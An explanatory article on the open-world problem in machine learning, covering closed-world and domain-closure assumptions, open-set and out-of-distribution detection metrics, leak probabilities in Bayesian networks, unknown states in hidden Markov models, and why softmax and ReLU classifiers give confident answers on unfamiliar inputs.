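# The open-world problem in machine learning: unknown, appearing and disappearing entities

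## What does it mean for a system to assume a closed world?

Most machine learning systems work from a list that someone fixed before the system went into use. An image classifier has a list of labels, a diagnostic network has a list of diseases and symptoms, and an airline database has a list of flights. The open-world problem arises when something in the world is missing from the list, or something on the list no longer exists. Researchers in database theory, statistics, computer vision and radar engineering have all worked on this problem, under names that overlap and sometimes conflict.

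A classifier for hospital emergency departments is a small example of the difficulty. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on 6,000 photographs from two Korean emergency centres. Every photograph showed urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) or cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection. The network correctly labelled 96 of 100 photographs from a third hospital. It computes a probability for each of the three conditions and outputs the most probable one. A leg swollen by deep vein thrombosis can look like cellulitis, and a drug rash can look like hives, but the network would still give either patient one of its three labels. The 96% doesn't measure how it performs on such patients, because the team found its photographs by searching for confirmed cases of the three diagnoses and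 did not count the people who came in with anything else.

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested how programs handle conditions missing from their training data. In a 2019 competition, they gave teams 25,331 training images covering eight diagnoses, then scored the programs on images that also included scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections. The teams knew that unlisted conditions would appear and could submit a ninth answer, "not trained", but this helped very little. Across the 25 best programs, 47% of the images of unlisted conditions were labelled as cancers, most often as basal cell carcinoma, probably because that cancer is pink, like most scars and inflamed patches. Dermatologists who took the same test also found it hard, but they classified 26% of the unlisted images correctly, compared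 with 6% for the programs.

Newer image models have the same problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, built a plankton classifier on DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder, and tested it on images of organisms and air bubbles outside its ten categories. It gave 28% of these images a wrong label with more than 90% confidence. It also repeatedly mistook particular unlisted categories for particular listed ones, which inflates the counts of the listed groups and might lead a biologist to infer a bloom that never happened.

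An *entity* is an individual thing a system may have to represent, such as a person, an aircraft or a company. A *class* is a kind of thing, such as "bicycle", to which many entities belong. A *state* is the condition an entity is in at a given time, such as moving, closed or no longer existing. The skin classifier has only a list of classes. It keeps no record of individual patients and has no output for whether a rash is spreading or healing.

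### Closed world, unique names, domain closure

The phrase "closed world" comes from work on databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, asked what a question-answering system should conclude from a missing entry. If an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a user will conclude that it does not. This conclusion relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever is not listed, and does not follow from what is listed, is false. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves the question undecided.

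Reiter's second example shows how the two assumptions lead to different answers. A database lists four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, a system using the open-world assumption cannot name anyone, because no entry states that c or d does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, it answers "c and d", which is what most people would want. The closed-world assumption also requires much less storage. To cover all twelve possible teacher–student pairs, an open-world database would need eight negative facts as well as the four positive ones, and for an airline the negative facts would outnumber the positive ones many times over. However, the closed-world convention, in Reiter's words, "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If c does teach B but a clerk forgot to enter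 it, the system still answers "c and d", with no indication that a fact is missing.

Formally, the closed-world assumption adds to the database the negation of every elementary statement that the database does not prove. An answer is then whatever follows from the enlarged collection. This collection can be inconsistent even when the original database is consistent. For example, a database containing only the statement "P(a) or P(b)" proves neither P(a) nor P(b), so both negations are added, and together they contradict the original statement. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent *Horn* database, one in which each statement, written as a list of alternatives, has at most one alternative that is not negated. Plain tables of facts meet that condition, but a database that records uncertainty between two possibilities may not.

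The closed-world assumption described above concerns facts about objects. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) made two separate assumptions about which objects exist. *Domain closure* holds that the individuals in the database are "all and only the existing individuals". *Unique names* holds that individuals with different names are different individuals.

Stuart Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* illustrates the unique names and domain closure assumptions with an example. A system is given the facts that Bill is the father of William and that Bill is the father of Junior. If asked how many children Bill has, a database query returns exactly two, but under open semantics the answer is one or more, with no upper limit. Bill might have only one child, because "William" and "Junior" could be two names for the same boy, which unique names would forbid.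 He might have more than two, because he could have a daughter nobody has mentioned, which domain closure would forbid.

Both assumptions soon fail when a system has to read text or sensor data, where objects do not come with identifiers. In 2002 the citation index CiteSeer reported over 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, after extracting them from citations full of misspellings and variant formats. Some probability models drop both assumptions and infer the number and identity of objects.

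Machine learning adopted the phrase "closed world" and uses it more loosely. In *Open-world Machine Learning*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) use it to mean that the environment is stationary and the model stays fixed after deployment, so the classes in use are the same as those in training. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use it to mean that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Reiter's rule about unproved facts hardly applies in either case, because a classifier stores no facts. A classifier's assumption is closer to domain closure, applied to kinds of thing instead of individuals. The emergency-department network, for example, covers only hives, shingles and cellulitis, and because their three probabilities must sum to one, it cannot assign any probability to a fourth condition.

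### Three departures from the list

The world can depart from a system's list in at least three ways, and the literature often runs them together.

One way the closed-world assumption can fail is that a new class appears. Zhu and colleagues give the example of COVID-19. A model trained on earlier lung data has no label for the disease and cannot reliably diagnose it. Most work on this problem is called open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection, and much of it uses images.

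An unknown entity can also be a new individual of a known class. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) points out that authorship attribution, in which a system decides who wrote a text, has to separate known writers from impostors. An impostor is a new individual but, like the known writers, a person. Whether a new individual causes trouble depends on whether the system's list contains classes or individuals. A bicycle detector is meant to detect bicycles it has never encountered, but a hotel's greeting system that works from a list of guests has to detect when somebody new walks in. Where each individual has a record, the problem arises mainly in face and speaker recognition. Multitarget tracking and the probability models just mentioned deal with cases where even the number of individuals is uncertain.

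The term "open-set recognition" covers both unknown individuals and unknown classes, because a recognition system with a gallery of enrolled people treats each person as a class. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes the task as handling classes absent from training or from enrolment. Treating the two alike does no harm when the system decides to reject an input, since in both cases it has looked for a good match and failed to find one. But adding a new guest to the system afterwards takes one new record, while adding a new disease takes a set of examples, a label that doctors agree on, and usually a retrained model.

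The third departure is a known individual that changes state or ceases to exist. In Russell's radar example, each rotation of the dish produces a set of unlabelled blips from aircraft that may appear or disappear between rotations. An aircraft that has landed produces no blip, but neither does one that the radar missed, so a tracking program has to weigh the two explanations. The field of multitarget tracking studies this problem. Databases have a similar problem, because the closed-world assumption treats missing entries as false but does not correct outdated ones. If an airline dropped a route last month, the database still treats the route as true until somebody deletes it. A detector for new classes would not help in either case, because the aircraft and the route still belong to known classes.

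### Novelty, open sets, out-of-distribution inputs and drift

The names of the detection tasks make it harder to read across the field. *Novelty detection* means flagging inputs that differ from the training data, usually without using class labels. *Open-set recognition* means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. In practice, that different distribution nearly always contains different classes.

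Yang and colleagues illustrate the differences with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A novelty detector might learn from six of the ten digits and flag the other four, but it need not tell one digit from another. An open-set recogniser gets the same split and must also name the six known digits correctly. OOD detection usually treats a whole dataset as known, such as the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10, and draws its unknowns from a different dataset, such as photographs of house numbers.

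Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem tested differently, though OOD detection covers more kinds of learning task and more readily allows extra training data. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), also gives the benchmark set-up as the main difference. This difference affects scores because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the unknowns in OOD tests tend to be less similar in meaning to the known classes, and similar unknowns are harder to reject. A good score on house numbers is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle an eleventh class of animal photographs.

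The surveys define novelty detection differently. Yang and colleagues say it can involve one known class or many. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats it as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with only one known class. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) distinguishes novelties from anomalies, so that for a system that knows horses, a new breed of horse is a novelty and a zebra is an anomaly. A reader comparing results has to check which definition each paper uses.

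In *concept drift*, the list of known labels or inputs is still right, but the things on it no longer look or behave as they did in training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity, which fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. If X is the input and Y the correct output, drift may alter P(X), the mix of inputs, or P(Y|X), the output that goes with a given input. Tamang and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for a change in P(X). Their term "concept shift" also covers new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Including new classes under this term is unfortunate because they need a different remedy. Fresh data with the old labels can correct drift, but more pictures of cats and dogs will not give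 the classifier a label for the fox. Drift also differs from a change of state, which happens to one entity and can leave the general pattern unchanged.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Researchers who test such detectors often report two numbers. Suppose a detector gives every input a novelty score, and a tester tries it on 20 known inputs and 10 unknown ones. Eighteen of the known inputs score lower than every unknown input. The other two, perhaps blurred photographs, score higher than four of the unknown inputs and lower than the remaining six.

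AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random unknown input as more novel than a random known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one known and one unknown input. The eighteen easy inputs contribute 180 correctly ordered pairs and the two blurred ones contribute 12, so the AUROC is 192/200, or 0.96.

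FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unknowns that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. ("Positive" means "accepted as known".) To accept 19 of the 20 known inputs, the tester has to accept one of the blurred photographs, and therefore also the four unknowns that score below it. FPR@95 is therefore 4 out of 10, or 40%. The detector looks excellent by AUROC and poor by FPR@95 because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while FPR@95 uses a single threshold, as anyone who deploys a detector must.

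Some papers reverse the second measure. Chen and colleagues fix the share of unknowns that the detector catches at 95% and count the known inputs it rejects. In the example, catching at least 95% of ten unknowns means catching all ten, which also means rejecting the two blurred photographs, so the result is 2 out of 20, or 10%. In their plankton tests, a threshold set this way, with the classifier's own confidence as the score, rejected so many genuine specimens of listed species that the abundance estimates were badly off in all three datasets.

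## How do Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models fix what can exist?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with a probability table for each one. Arrows run from some variables to others that depend on them. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so mathematicians call the diagram a directed acyclic graph. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows leading into it, and its table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete description of the world, the network multiplies one entry from each table:

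P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

*Unifying Logic and Probability* illustrates this with an example from Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks. Burglary and Earthquake each have an arrow to Alarm, and all three variables are either true or false, which makes eight possible worlds. Suppose that on a given night the chance of a burglary is 0.01 and the chance of an earthquake is 0.02. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.9 after a burglary alone, 0.3 after an earthquake alone and 0.001 after neither. The world with a burglary, no earthquake and a sounding alarm then has probability 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.00882. The four worlds in which the alarm sounds add up to 0.0159. If it does sound, the probability of a burglary is therefore 57%, that of an earthquake 39% and that of neither 6%. (The first two overlap slightly, since both can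 happen on one night.)

The network fixes both its variables and the values each one can take. It has no variable for a flood or a second house, and Alarm can be true or false but not "stolen" or "disconnected". The probabilities of the eight worlds sum to one, so any other world has probability zero.

Adding a neighbour's house means adding a second Burglary variable and a second Alarm variable, copying their tables, and drawing an arrow from Earthquake to the new alarm. The network now has five variables and 32 possible worlds. Early users built such networks by hand or with programs that used loops, and later software made the repetition easier. But in all these tools a fixed program builds the structure, so every possible world has the same variables connected in the same way, and the network cannot infer from the alarms that a third house exists.

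Removing a house also causes errors. Suppose builders demolish the neighbour's house, but the monitoring company keeps recording its alarm as silent. When Pearl's alarm sounds, the network treats that silence as evidence against an earthquake and lowers the probability of an earthquake from 39% to 30%. This calculation would be correct if both houses were still standing.

### A disease that nobody listed

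Suppose a diagnostic network has one variable for a patient's disease, with three possible values. Diseases A, B and C have prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they produce a certain symptom with probability 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. A patient arrives with the symptom. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides by the total:

| Disease | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
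|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 | 33% |
| B | 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004 | 19% |
| C | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0010 | 48% |
| Total | 0.0021 | 100% |

None of the three diseases explains the symptom well, since even C produces it in only one case in a hundred. The posteriors don't show this, because after dividing by the total they would be the same if all three likelihoods were a hundred times larger.

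Suppose a fourth disease has a prior of 1% and produces the symptom half the time. Adding it to the network means scaling the other priors by 0.99 to make room. The new disease contributes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, against about 0.0021 for the other three together, so its posterior is 71%. Disease C falls from 48% to 14%. A doctor using the three-disease network would have treated C as the leading diagnosis when a disease missing from the network was five times as probable.

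The total of 0.0021 is a warning sign, because it is the probability that the network assigned to the symptom before it had any data on the patient. But a low total is hard to interpret by itself. If a record has ten independent yes-or-no findings, each equally likely to be yes or no, any set of results has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so an ordinary patient with a long record also gets a low total.

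An obvious repair is to add a value called "other" to the disease variable, but somebody has to supply its prior and its likelihood. With a prior of 1%, "other" gets a posterior of 71% if it produces the symptom half the time, 19% if one time in twenty, and 1% if one time in 500. Data on the three listed diseases cannot be used to estimate this likelihood, because it is an average over diseases that nobody has described. A network with many symptoms needs a likelihood for "other" for each symptom.

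### Leak probabilities

Many diagnostic networks allow a patient to have several diseases at once. Each disease has its own variable, so there is no single list of diseases to which a designer could add "other". The usual partial fix is a *leak probability*, the chance that a symptom appears when all its listed causes are absent. In the alarm table, the 0.001 probability of an alarm with no burglary and no earthquake is a leak probability. It covers all unlisted causes, such as cats and faulty wiring.

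Leaks usually accompany a shortcut called the noisy-OR. A full table for a symptom with n possible causes needs 2ⁿ entries. The noisy-OR needs only one number per cause, because it assumes that each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the symptom. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, added a base rate for "all other causes". (Henrion presented the paper in 1987. Like several others on leaks, it carries the date of its online republication.) The network was for diagnosing root damage in apple trees, and one of its variables was growth late in the season. An expert put the chance of late growth at 0.1 with no listed cause, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone and 0.8 after late pruning alone. To combine the last two, the formula removes the background rate from each and multiplies the chances that nothing triggers growth:

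1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) = 0.91

The expert, asked directly about a warm autumn with late pruning, had said 0.9.

Designers have kept using leaks. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes a network for diagnosing cars that will not start, with nine listed faults and three leaks. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) uses a leak to represent causes outside its medical model, and *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) includes a leak in networks learned from data.

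A leak makes a list of causes complete by definition, since every cause is either listed or part of the leak. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013) therefore wrote in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* that a leak can "enforce the closed-world assumption". Their network for liver and bile-duct disease had 448 variables, and the team had to assess leak probabilities for all but 74. They could also calculate how a leak should change when they removed a known disease from the network. Suppose the leak for an enlarged liver is 0.02, and the removed disease affects 10% of patients and enlarges the liver in half of them. The chance that neither the old leak nor the removed disease enlarges the liver is 0.98 × 0.95, so the new leak is 1 − 0.931, or about 0.07. This calculation requires the disease's prior probability and the strength of its link to the symptom, and nobody knows these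 for a disease that medicine has yet to describe.

Leaks also work poorly when one unlisted disease causes several symptoms. In *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013), as in most such models, each symptom has its own leak, and the leaks are independent. Suppose three symptoms each have a leak of 0.02, and the only listed disease affects one patient in a thousand and produces each symptom with probability 0.3. For a patient with one of the symptoms, the network gives the listed disease a probability of about 1.5%, and the leak accounts for the rest. For a patient with all three, the leaks would have to coincide, which has a probability of 8 in a million, so the probability of the listed disease rises to 79%. If the real cause is a new disease that always produces all three symptoms, the network's diagnosis gets worse as the evidence for the new disease gets stronger. A single "other disease"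 variable with arrows to all three symptoms would avoid this. Henrion's apple-tree network has such a variable for other root problems, but the network's designer had to estimate a probability for every arrow.

### Hidden Markov models and the forward recursion

A hidden Markov model describes a system whose state changes over time and can be observed only indirectly. At each step the system is in one of K states, and that state produces an observation. The model's initial probabilities πᵢ give the chance of starting in state i. Entry aᵢⱼ of the K × K transition matrix is the chance of moving from state i to state j in one step. The emission matrix gives bⱼ(o), the chance that state j produces observation o. Each row of both matrices sums to one, so the system always moves to a listed state and always produces a listed observation.

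For example, suppose a cutting tool is either sharp or worn, and a microphone picks up either a hum or a rattle. The tool starts sharp with probability 0.9. At each step, a sharp tool becomes worn with probability 0.1, and somebody replaces a worn tool with a sharp one with probability 0.2. A sharp tool hums with probability 0.8 and a worn tool with probability 0.3; otherwise, the tool rattles.

The *forward recursion* calculates how probable each state is after each sound. It keeps one number per state, αₜ(j), which is the joint probability of all observations so far and of being in state j now:

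α₁(j) = πⱼ × bⱼ(o₁)

αₜ(j) = bⱼ(oₜ) × [α₍ₜ₋₁₎(1) × a₁ⱼ + … + α₍ₜ₋₁₎(K) × a_Kⱼ]

Suppose the first sound is a hum and the second is a rattle. After the hum, the number for "sharp" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and for "worn" it is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. By the second sound, the tool could be worn because it was sharp and wore out (0.72 × 0.1) or because it was already worn (0.03 × 0.8). These add up to 0.096, and multiplying by 0.7 for the rattle gives 0.0672. The same steps for "sharp" give 0.1308. Dividing 0.0672 by the sum of the two, 0.198, gives a 34% probability that the tool is worn. Because the recursion adds up the routes to each state at every step, it needs only a few operations per sound, even though a sequence of 100 sounds has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths through the two states.

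### An observation that never occurred in training

Now the tool screeches. If the training data contained no screeches, the simplest estimate of the sound's emission probability is zero in both states, because that estimate is the share of times each state produced the sound. The probability of every path through the states is a product that now includes a zero. Both α values become zero and stay zero, because each later value is calculated from earlier ones. When the program tries to calculate the probability that the tool is worn, it divides zero by zero.

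The common repair is to replace the zeros with a small floor. With a floor of 0.001 in both states (and the other entries lowered a little so that the rows still sum to one), the recursion works again, but the screech has no effect on the answer, even though it might be the best available sign that the tool is about to break. The probability of a worn tool after the screech is 34%, exactly what the transition matrix alone predicts, because the 0.001 appears in both α values and cancels in the division. A floor of 0.001 for "sharp" and 0.01 for "worn" would raise the probability of wear to 84%, but whoever chose the floors would be setting that tenfold difference without data.

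Models with continuous measurements have a similar problem. They usually give each state a bell-shaped Gaussian density, which never reaches zero, but a computer rounds extremely small values down to zero. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois recommend raising any density below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to that value in every state. A measurement far from all the states then has the same density in each, so, like the screech, it gives no information about which state produced it.

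### What happens when a new state appears

A new state may also produce measurements that the model can handle numerically. In *Online Degradation Assessment and Adaptive Fault Detection Using Modified Hidden Markov Model*, Lee, Li and Ni simulated this for a machine with two sensor signals. Their model had four states, with average readings of (20, 20), (20, 35), (35, 35) and (35, 20). It could only stay in a state or move to the next, with state 4 leading back to state 1. They then added a fifth state to the simulated machine but not to the model.

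In one run, the fifth state's readings centred on (28, 28), in the middle of the other four. The model's probabilities swung between the known states, which an alert operator might have noticed. In another run, the new readings centred on (50, 10), far from those of every listed state. The probabilities stabilised, and the model assigned state 1 a probability of 99.7%. Stable, confident output therefore did not show that the machine was in a listed state. Neural network classifiers can behave similarly, because the softmax function also forces their class probabilities to sum to one.

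State 1 absorbs the new data near (50, 10), even though the average reading of state 4 is much closer. Readings vary less in state 4, with a variance of 5 compared with 20 in state 1, so a reading at (50, 10) has a density about 450 times higher under state 1 than under state 4. State 3 fits the reading almost as well as state 1 does, but the model allows no move from state 4 to state 3. The choice of old state therefore depends on the spread of each state and the permitted transitions, as well as on distance.

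Absorbed data do further damage if the model continues to learn. The standard training method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, alternates between two steps. It calculates the probability of each state at each time, and then re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights. Capezza, Lepore and Paynabar (2024), in *Stream-Based Active Learning for Process Monitoring*, give the formula for a state's average reading:

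μᵢ = Σₜ γₜ(i) yₜ / Σₜ γₜ(i)

Here yₜ is the reading at time t and γₜ(i) is the probability of state i at that time, given all the readings. Suppose state 1 has 100 genuine readings that average 20 on the first signal, and is also assigned 50 readings from the new state, which average 50. Its average moves to 30, which is typical of neither state. If the two sets of readings had variances of 20 and 10, the combined variance is about 217. The new readings fit this wider distribution, so a later check for unusual data is less likely to flag them.

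### Adding an "unknown" state

Engineers have tried adding a state for everything the model's other states don't cover. Padhraic Smyth worked on the large antennas NASA uses to track spacecraft, which can have thousands of different faults, each of them rare. If there were 2,000 possible faults, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 18%. Since nobody could model them all, Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* used one state for normal operation, three for common faults and a fifth called "unknown".

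Smyth had to choose every number for the fifth state, which represented unknown faults. Its likelihood was flat, making all readings within certain limits equally probable, though Smyth called choosing such a distribution "basically ill-posed". Wider limits spread the probability more thinly and make the unknown state harder to trigger. Smyth also assumed that unknown faults would occur every 20 minutes on average and last 10 seconds, whereas known faults would occur every hour and last an hour. The average stay in a state is 1/(1 − aᵢᵢ) steps, where aᵢᵢ is the probability of remaining in that state at each step. The system took a reading every 4 seconds, so an average of 10 seconds means a 0.6 chance of remaining in the unknown state at each step.

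In a test on a 34-metre antenna in California, the model assigned some readings between the eighth and tenth minutes to the unknown state. These looked like false alarms until Smyth examined the sensor data and found large disturbances of unknown origin. A version without the model of normal and faulty readings also reported a problem then, but labelled it as one of the three known faults. When Smyth left various known faults out of training and then presented them to the model, it always assigned them to the unknown state. The results are encouraging, but an engineer who expects short, violent disturbances can choose numbers that suit them, and a slow fault that resembles normal operation would be harder to catch.

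Khan, Karg and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Falls with X-Factor Hidden Markov Models*, faced the same choices with data from wearable sensors that had recorded normal activities but no falls. One of their models had a state for each activity and an extra state for falls. The extra state needed a new row and column in the transition matrix, with no data to fill them, so the team set the probability of moving from an activity to a fall at 0.05 and of remaining in the fall state at 0.95. They modelled the fall state's readings by averaging those of the known activities and widening the spread. They chose how much to widen it by using odd readings in the normal data as substitutes for falls. This works to the extent that falls resemble those odd readings, which might come from a sensor glitch or an unusual way of sitting down.

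### Why spare states do not solve the problem

If a model has more states than it needs, training in practice assigns the spare ones some of the data belonging to other states, rather than leaving them empty for new conditions. The Baum–Welch formula has nothing to average for an empty state. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) shows that several fitted states can share one true state without changing the probability of any sequence of observations. No amount of data can then determine the separate probabilities of those fitted states, although their combined probability remains meaningful. *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (2026) shows that when the number of states is wrong, the average probabilities of the fitted states need not match how common the true states are.

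Spare states also absorb the model's other errors. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated data with features that a basic model omits, such as outliers, daily patterns and differences between individual animals. Extra states tended to absorb these features, so two standard criteria for choosing the number of states often chose too many. An ecologist who found a fifth state in a muskox's movements therefore could not conclude that the animal had a fifth kind of behaviour. *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) notes that when a model's assumptions are wrong, even a very large sample leads only to the closest available approximation, which may have the wrong number of states.

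Outside information can help determine how many states a model needs. Capezza and colleagues monitored spot welds in car manufacturing, where sensor readings cost almost nothing but an ultrasonic test of each weld is expensive. Their method uses part of a limited testing budget to test welds whose readings might come from a state nobody has seen. A test that reveals a new fault raises the minimum number of states the model may have. Other models, such as the one in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026), can add states as data arrive.

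### Which changes of state these models can follow

Hidden Markov models were designed for changes among listed states and handle them well. If the cutting tool wears out, is replaced and wears out again, the forward recursion tracks these changes. The model can also represent the end of an entity's existence, provided the designer anticipates it and adds a state such as "scrapped", with a probability of 1 of remaining there.

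A change in the transition rates is harder to handle, because the basic model uses the same matrix at every step. Suppose a state has a 0.99 chance of continuing, so that it lasts 100 steps on average, and a change of material cuts this to 10 steps. The model still starts each step with odds of 99 to 1 against a switch, when the right odds are now 9 to 1. It therefore needs a likelihood ratio about eleven times as high to detect a switch, and detects many switches late or not at all. Retraining on recent data can correct the rates, except for those that start at zero, because Baum–Welch calculates each new transition probability by multiplying by the old one. In the simulated machine, the model could never learn that state 4 had begun to lead to state 3.

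A dynamic Bayesian network extends the hidden Markov model by describing each moment with several variables, such as the tool's wear, its temperature and the flow of coolant. Arrows connect the variables within one moment and from each moment to the next. Ten true-or-false variables can describe 1,024 states, usually with far fewer numbers than a transition matrix over those states would need. But the network repeats the same variables and tables at every step. A network with position variables for two aircraft has no variable for the position of a third, and when one of the two lands, its position variable still has to take a value. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks*, gave aircraft tracking as an example of a problem that ordinary Bayesian networks handle poorly, because the number of aircraft has no fixed limit.

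## Why do neural networks give confident answers about things they have never seen?

A neural network classifier turns an image into a row of numbers called features, and its last layer turns the features into one score per class. Each class has an output unit in that layer, with one weight for every feature. The unit multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called a bias. The total is the class's score, or *logit*. A network with units only for "cat" and "dog" produces two logits and cannot produce a score for "airplane".

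The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities. If there are K classes with logits s₁ to s_K, the probability of class k is

P(k) = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)]

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Since exp(4) is 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "cat" is 54.6/55.6, or 98.2%. Suppose it then gives a photograph of an airplane logits of −4 and −8. Both are much lower, as they should be, but softmax again gives "cat" 98.2%. With two classes, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(s_dog − s_cat)), so the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 4 in both cases. Softmax discards the overall strength of the evidence, as the three-disease network did when it divided by its total. Some methods for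 detecting unknowns use the logits directly to recover it.

Making the probabilities sum to one is a design choice. A network can instead apply the sigmoid function to each logit separately, which gives every class its own probability between 0 and 1. The cat photograph would then get 98.2% for "cat" and 50% for "dog", while the airplane would get 1.8% and 0.03%. But this helps only if the airplane's logits are low, and the training data of a network trained only on cats and dogs contains no example for which both logits should be low.

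### Why training does not correct this

Designers usually train classifiers by minimising the *cross-entropy* loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives a cat photograph a 73% probability of being "cat", the loss is 0.31, and at 98.2% it is 0.018. Widening the gap between the correct label's logit and the others always lowers the loss, but adding 10 to every logit leaves it unchanged, so cross-entropy does not directly constrain the overall level of the logits.

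A classifier learns features that help it separate the classes it was trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a cat-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs. If the cats in training had pointed ears and the dogs had floppy ones, for example, a tail fin might count as a pointed ear. The airplane also has wings, but the network had no reason to learn a feature for wings because it would not have helped separate cats from dogs.

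*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a proof for training sets in which all the images are of one kind, such as X-rays. It divides the information in an image into class features, which help to predict the label, and domain features, which all the training images share. It assumes that training keeps as little information about the image as possible while still predicting the label. Under that assumption, the best solution keeps no domain features, because they add information without helping to predict the label. The paper gives the example of Barney, a purple cartoon character that a model might classify as a dinosaur, ignoring the colour.

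Real networks compress their inputs less thoroughly than the proof assumes, but the effect is still large. Models trained on medical images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of such images, also accepted 53% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), by the same team, measured how many independent directions the features use in ResNet-50, a standard image network. The network has 2,048 features, but on six of eight specialised datasets, including satellite photographs and tissue samples, they varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. The exceptions were rocks and rubbish, where images within a class differ so much that the network could not ignore the variation. When the team further trained DINOv2, the large pretrained encoder used in the plankton study, on one kind of image, the number of directions fell and the share of unknowns it wrongly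 accepted tended to rise. This makes the training objective a more likely cause of the errors than a poor starting point.

At the extreme, all the images in a class end up with the same features, a pattern known as *neural collapse*. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes each class as reduced to a single direction, with all other information suppressed. The loss isn't always so complete. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights learned in training separate the known classes but also discard information that could reveal an unknown. Their detector worked best when it used the features both before and after multiplying them by these weights, so some of the useful information had reached the last layer.

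Adding spare output units for classes that may turn up later does not by itself enable a network to recognise them. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses spare units that have no training examples. At the minimum of the loss, all the spare units have the same weights, at right angles to those of the known classes, so they cannot distinguish one new class from another. A spare unit is also never the right answer in training, so every training image pushes its score down. With sigmoid outputs, the spare units' scores on training images fall towards minus infinity as the loss approaches its minimum. The proof makes the idealised assumption that features can take any value, and the paper cites earlier work in which placeholder units did improve open-set recognition.

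### ReLU networks far from the training data

The training objective explains why a network may miss the difference between an airplane and a cat. Inputs with extreme values raise a separate, mathematical problem. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

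The theorem concerns networks whose units use the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the simplest case, a network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies every weighted sum and every ReLU output by ten, and therefore the logits too. If an input has logits of 1 and 0, the network gives the first class a probability of 73%. Scaling the input tenfold gives logits of 10 and 0, which raises the probability to 99.995% even though the scaled input contains no new evidence for the class.

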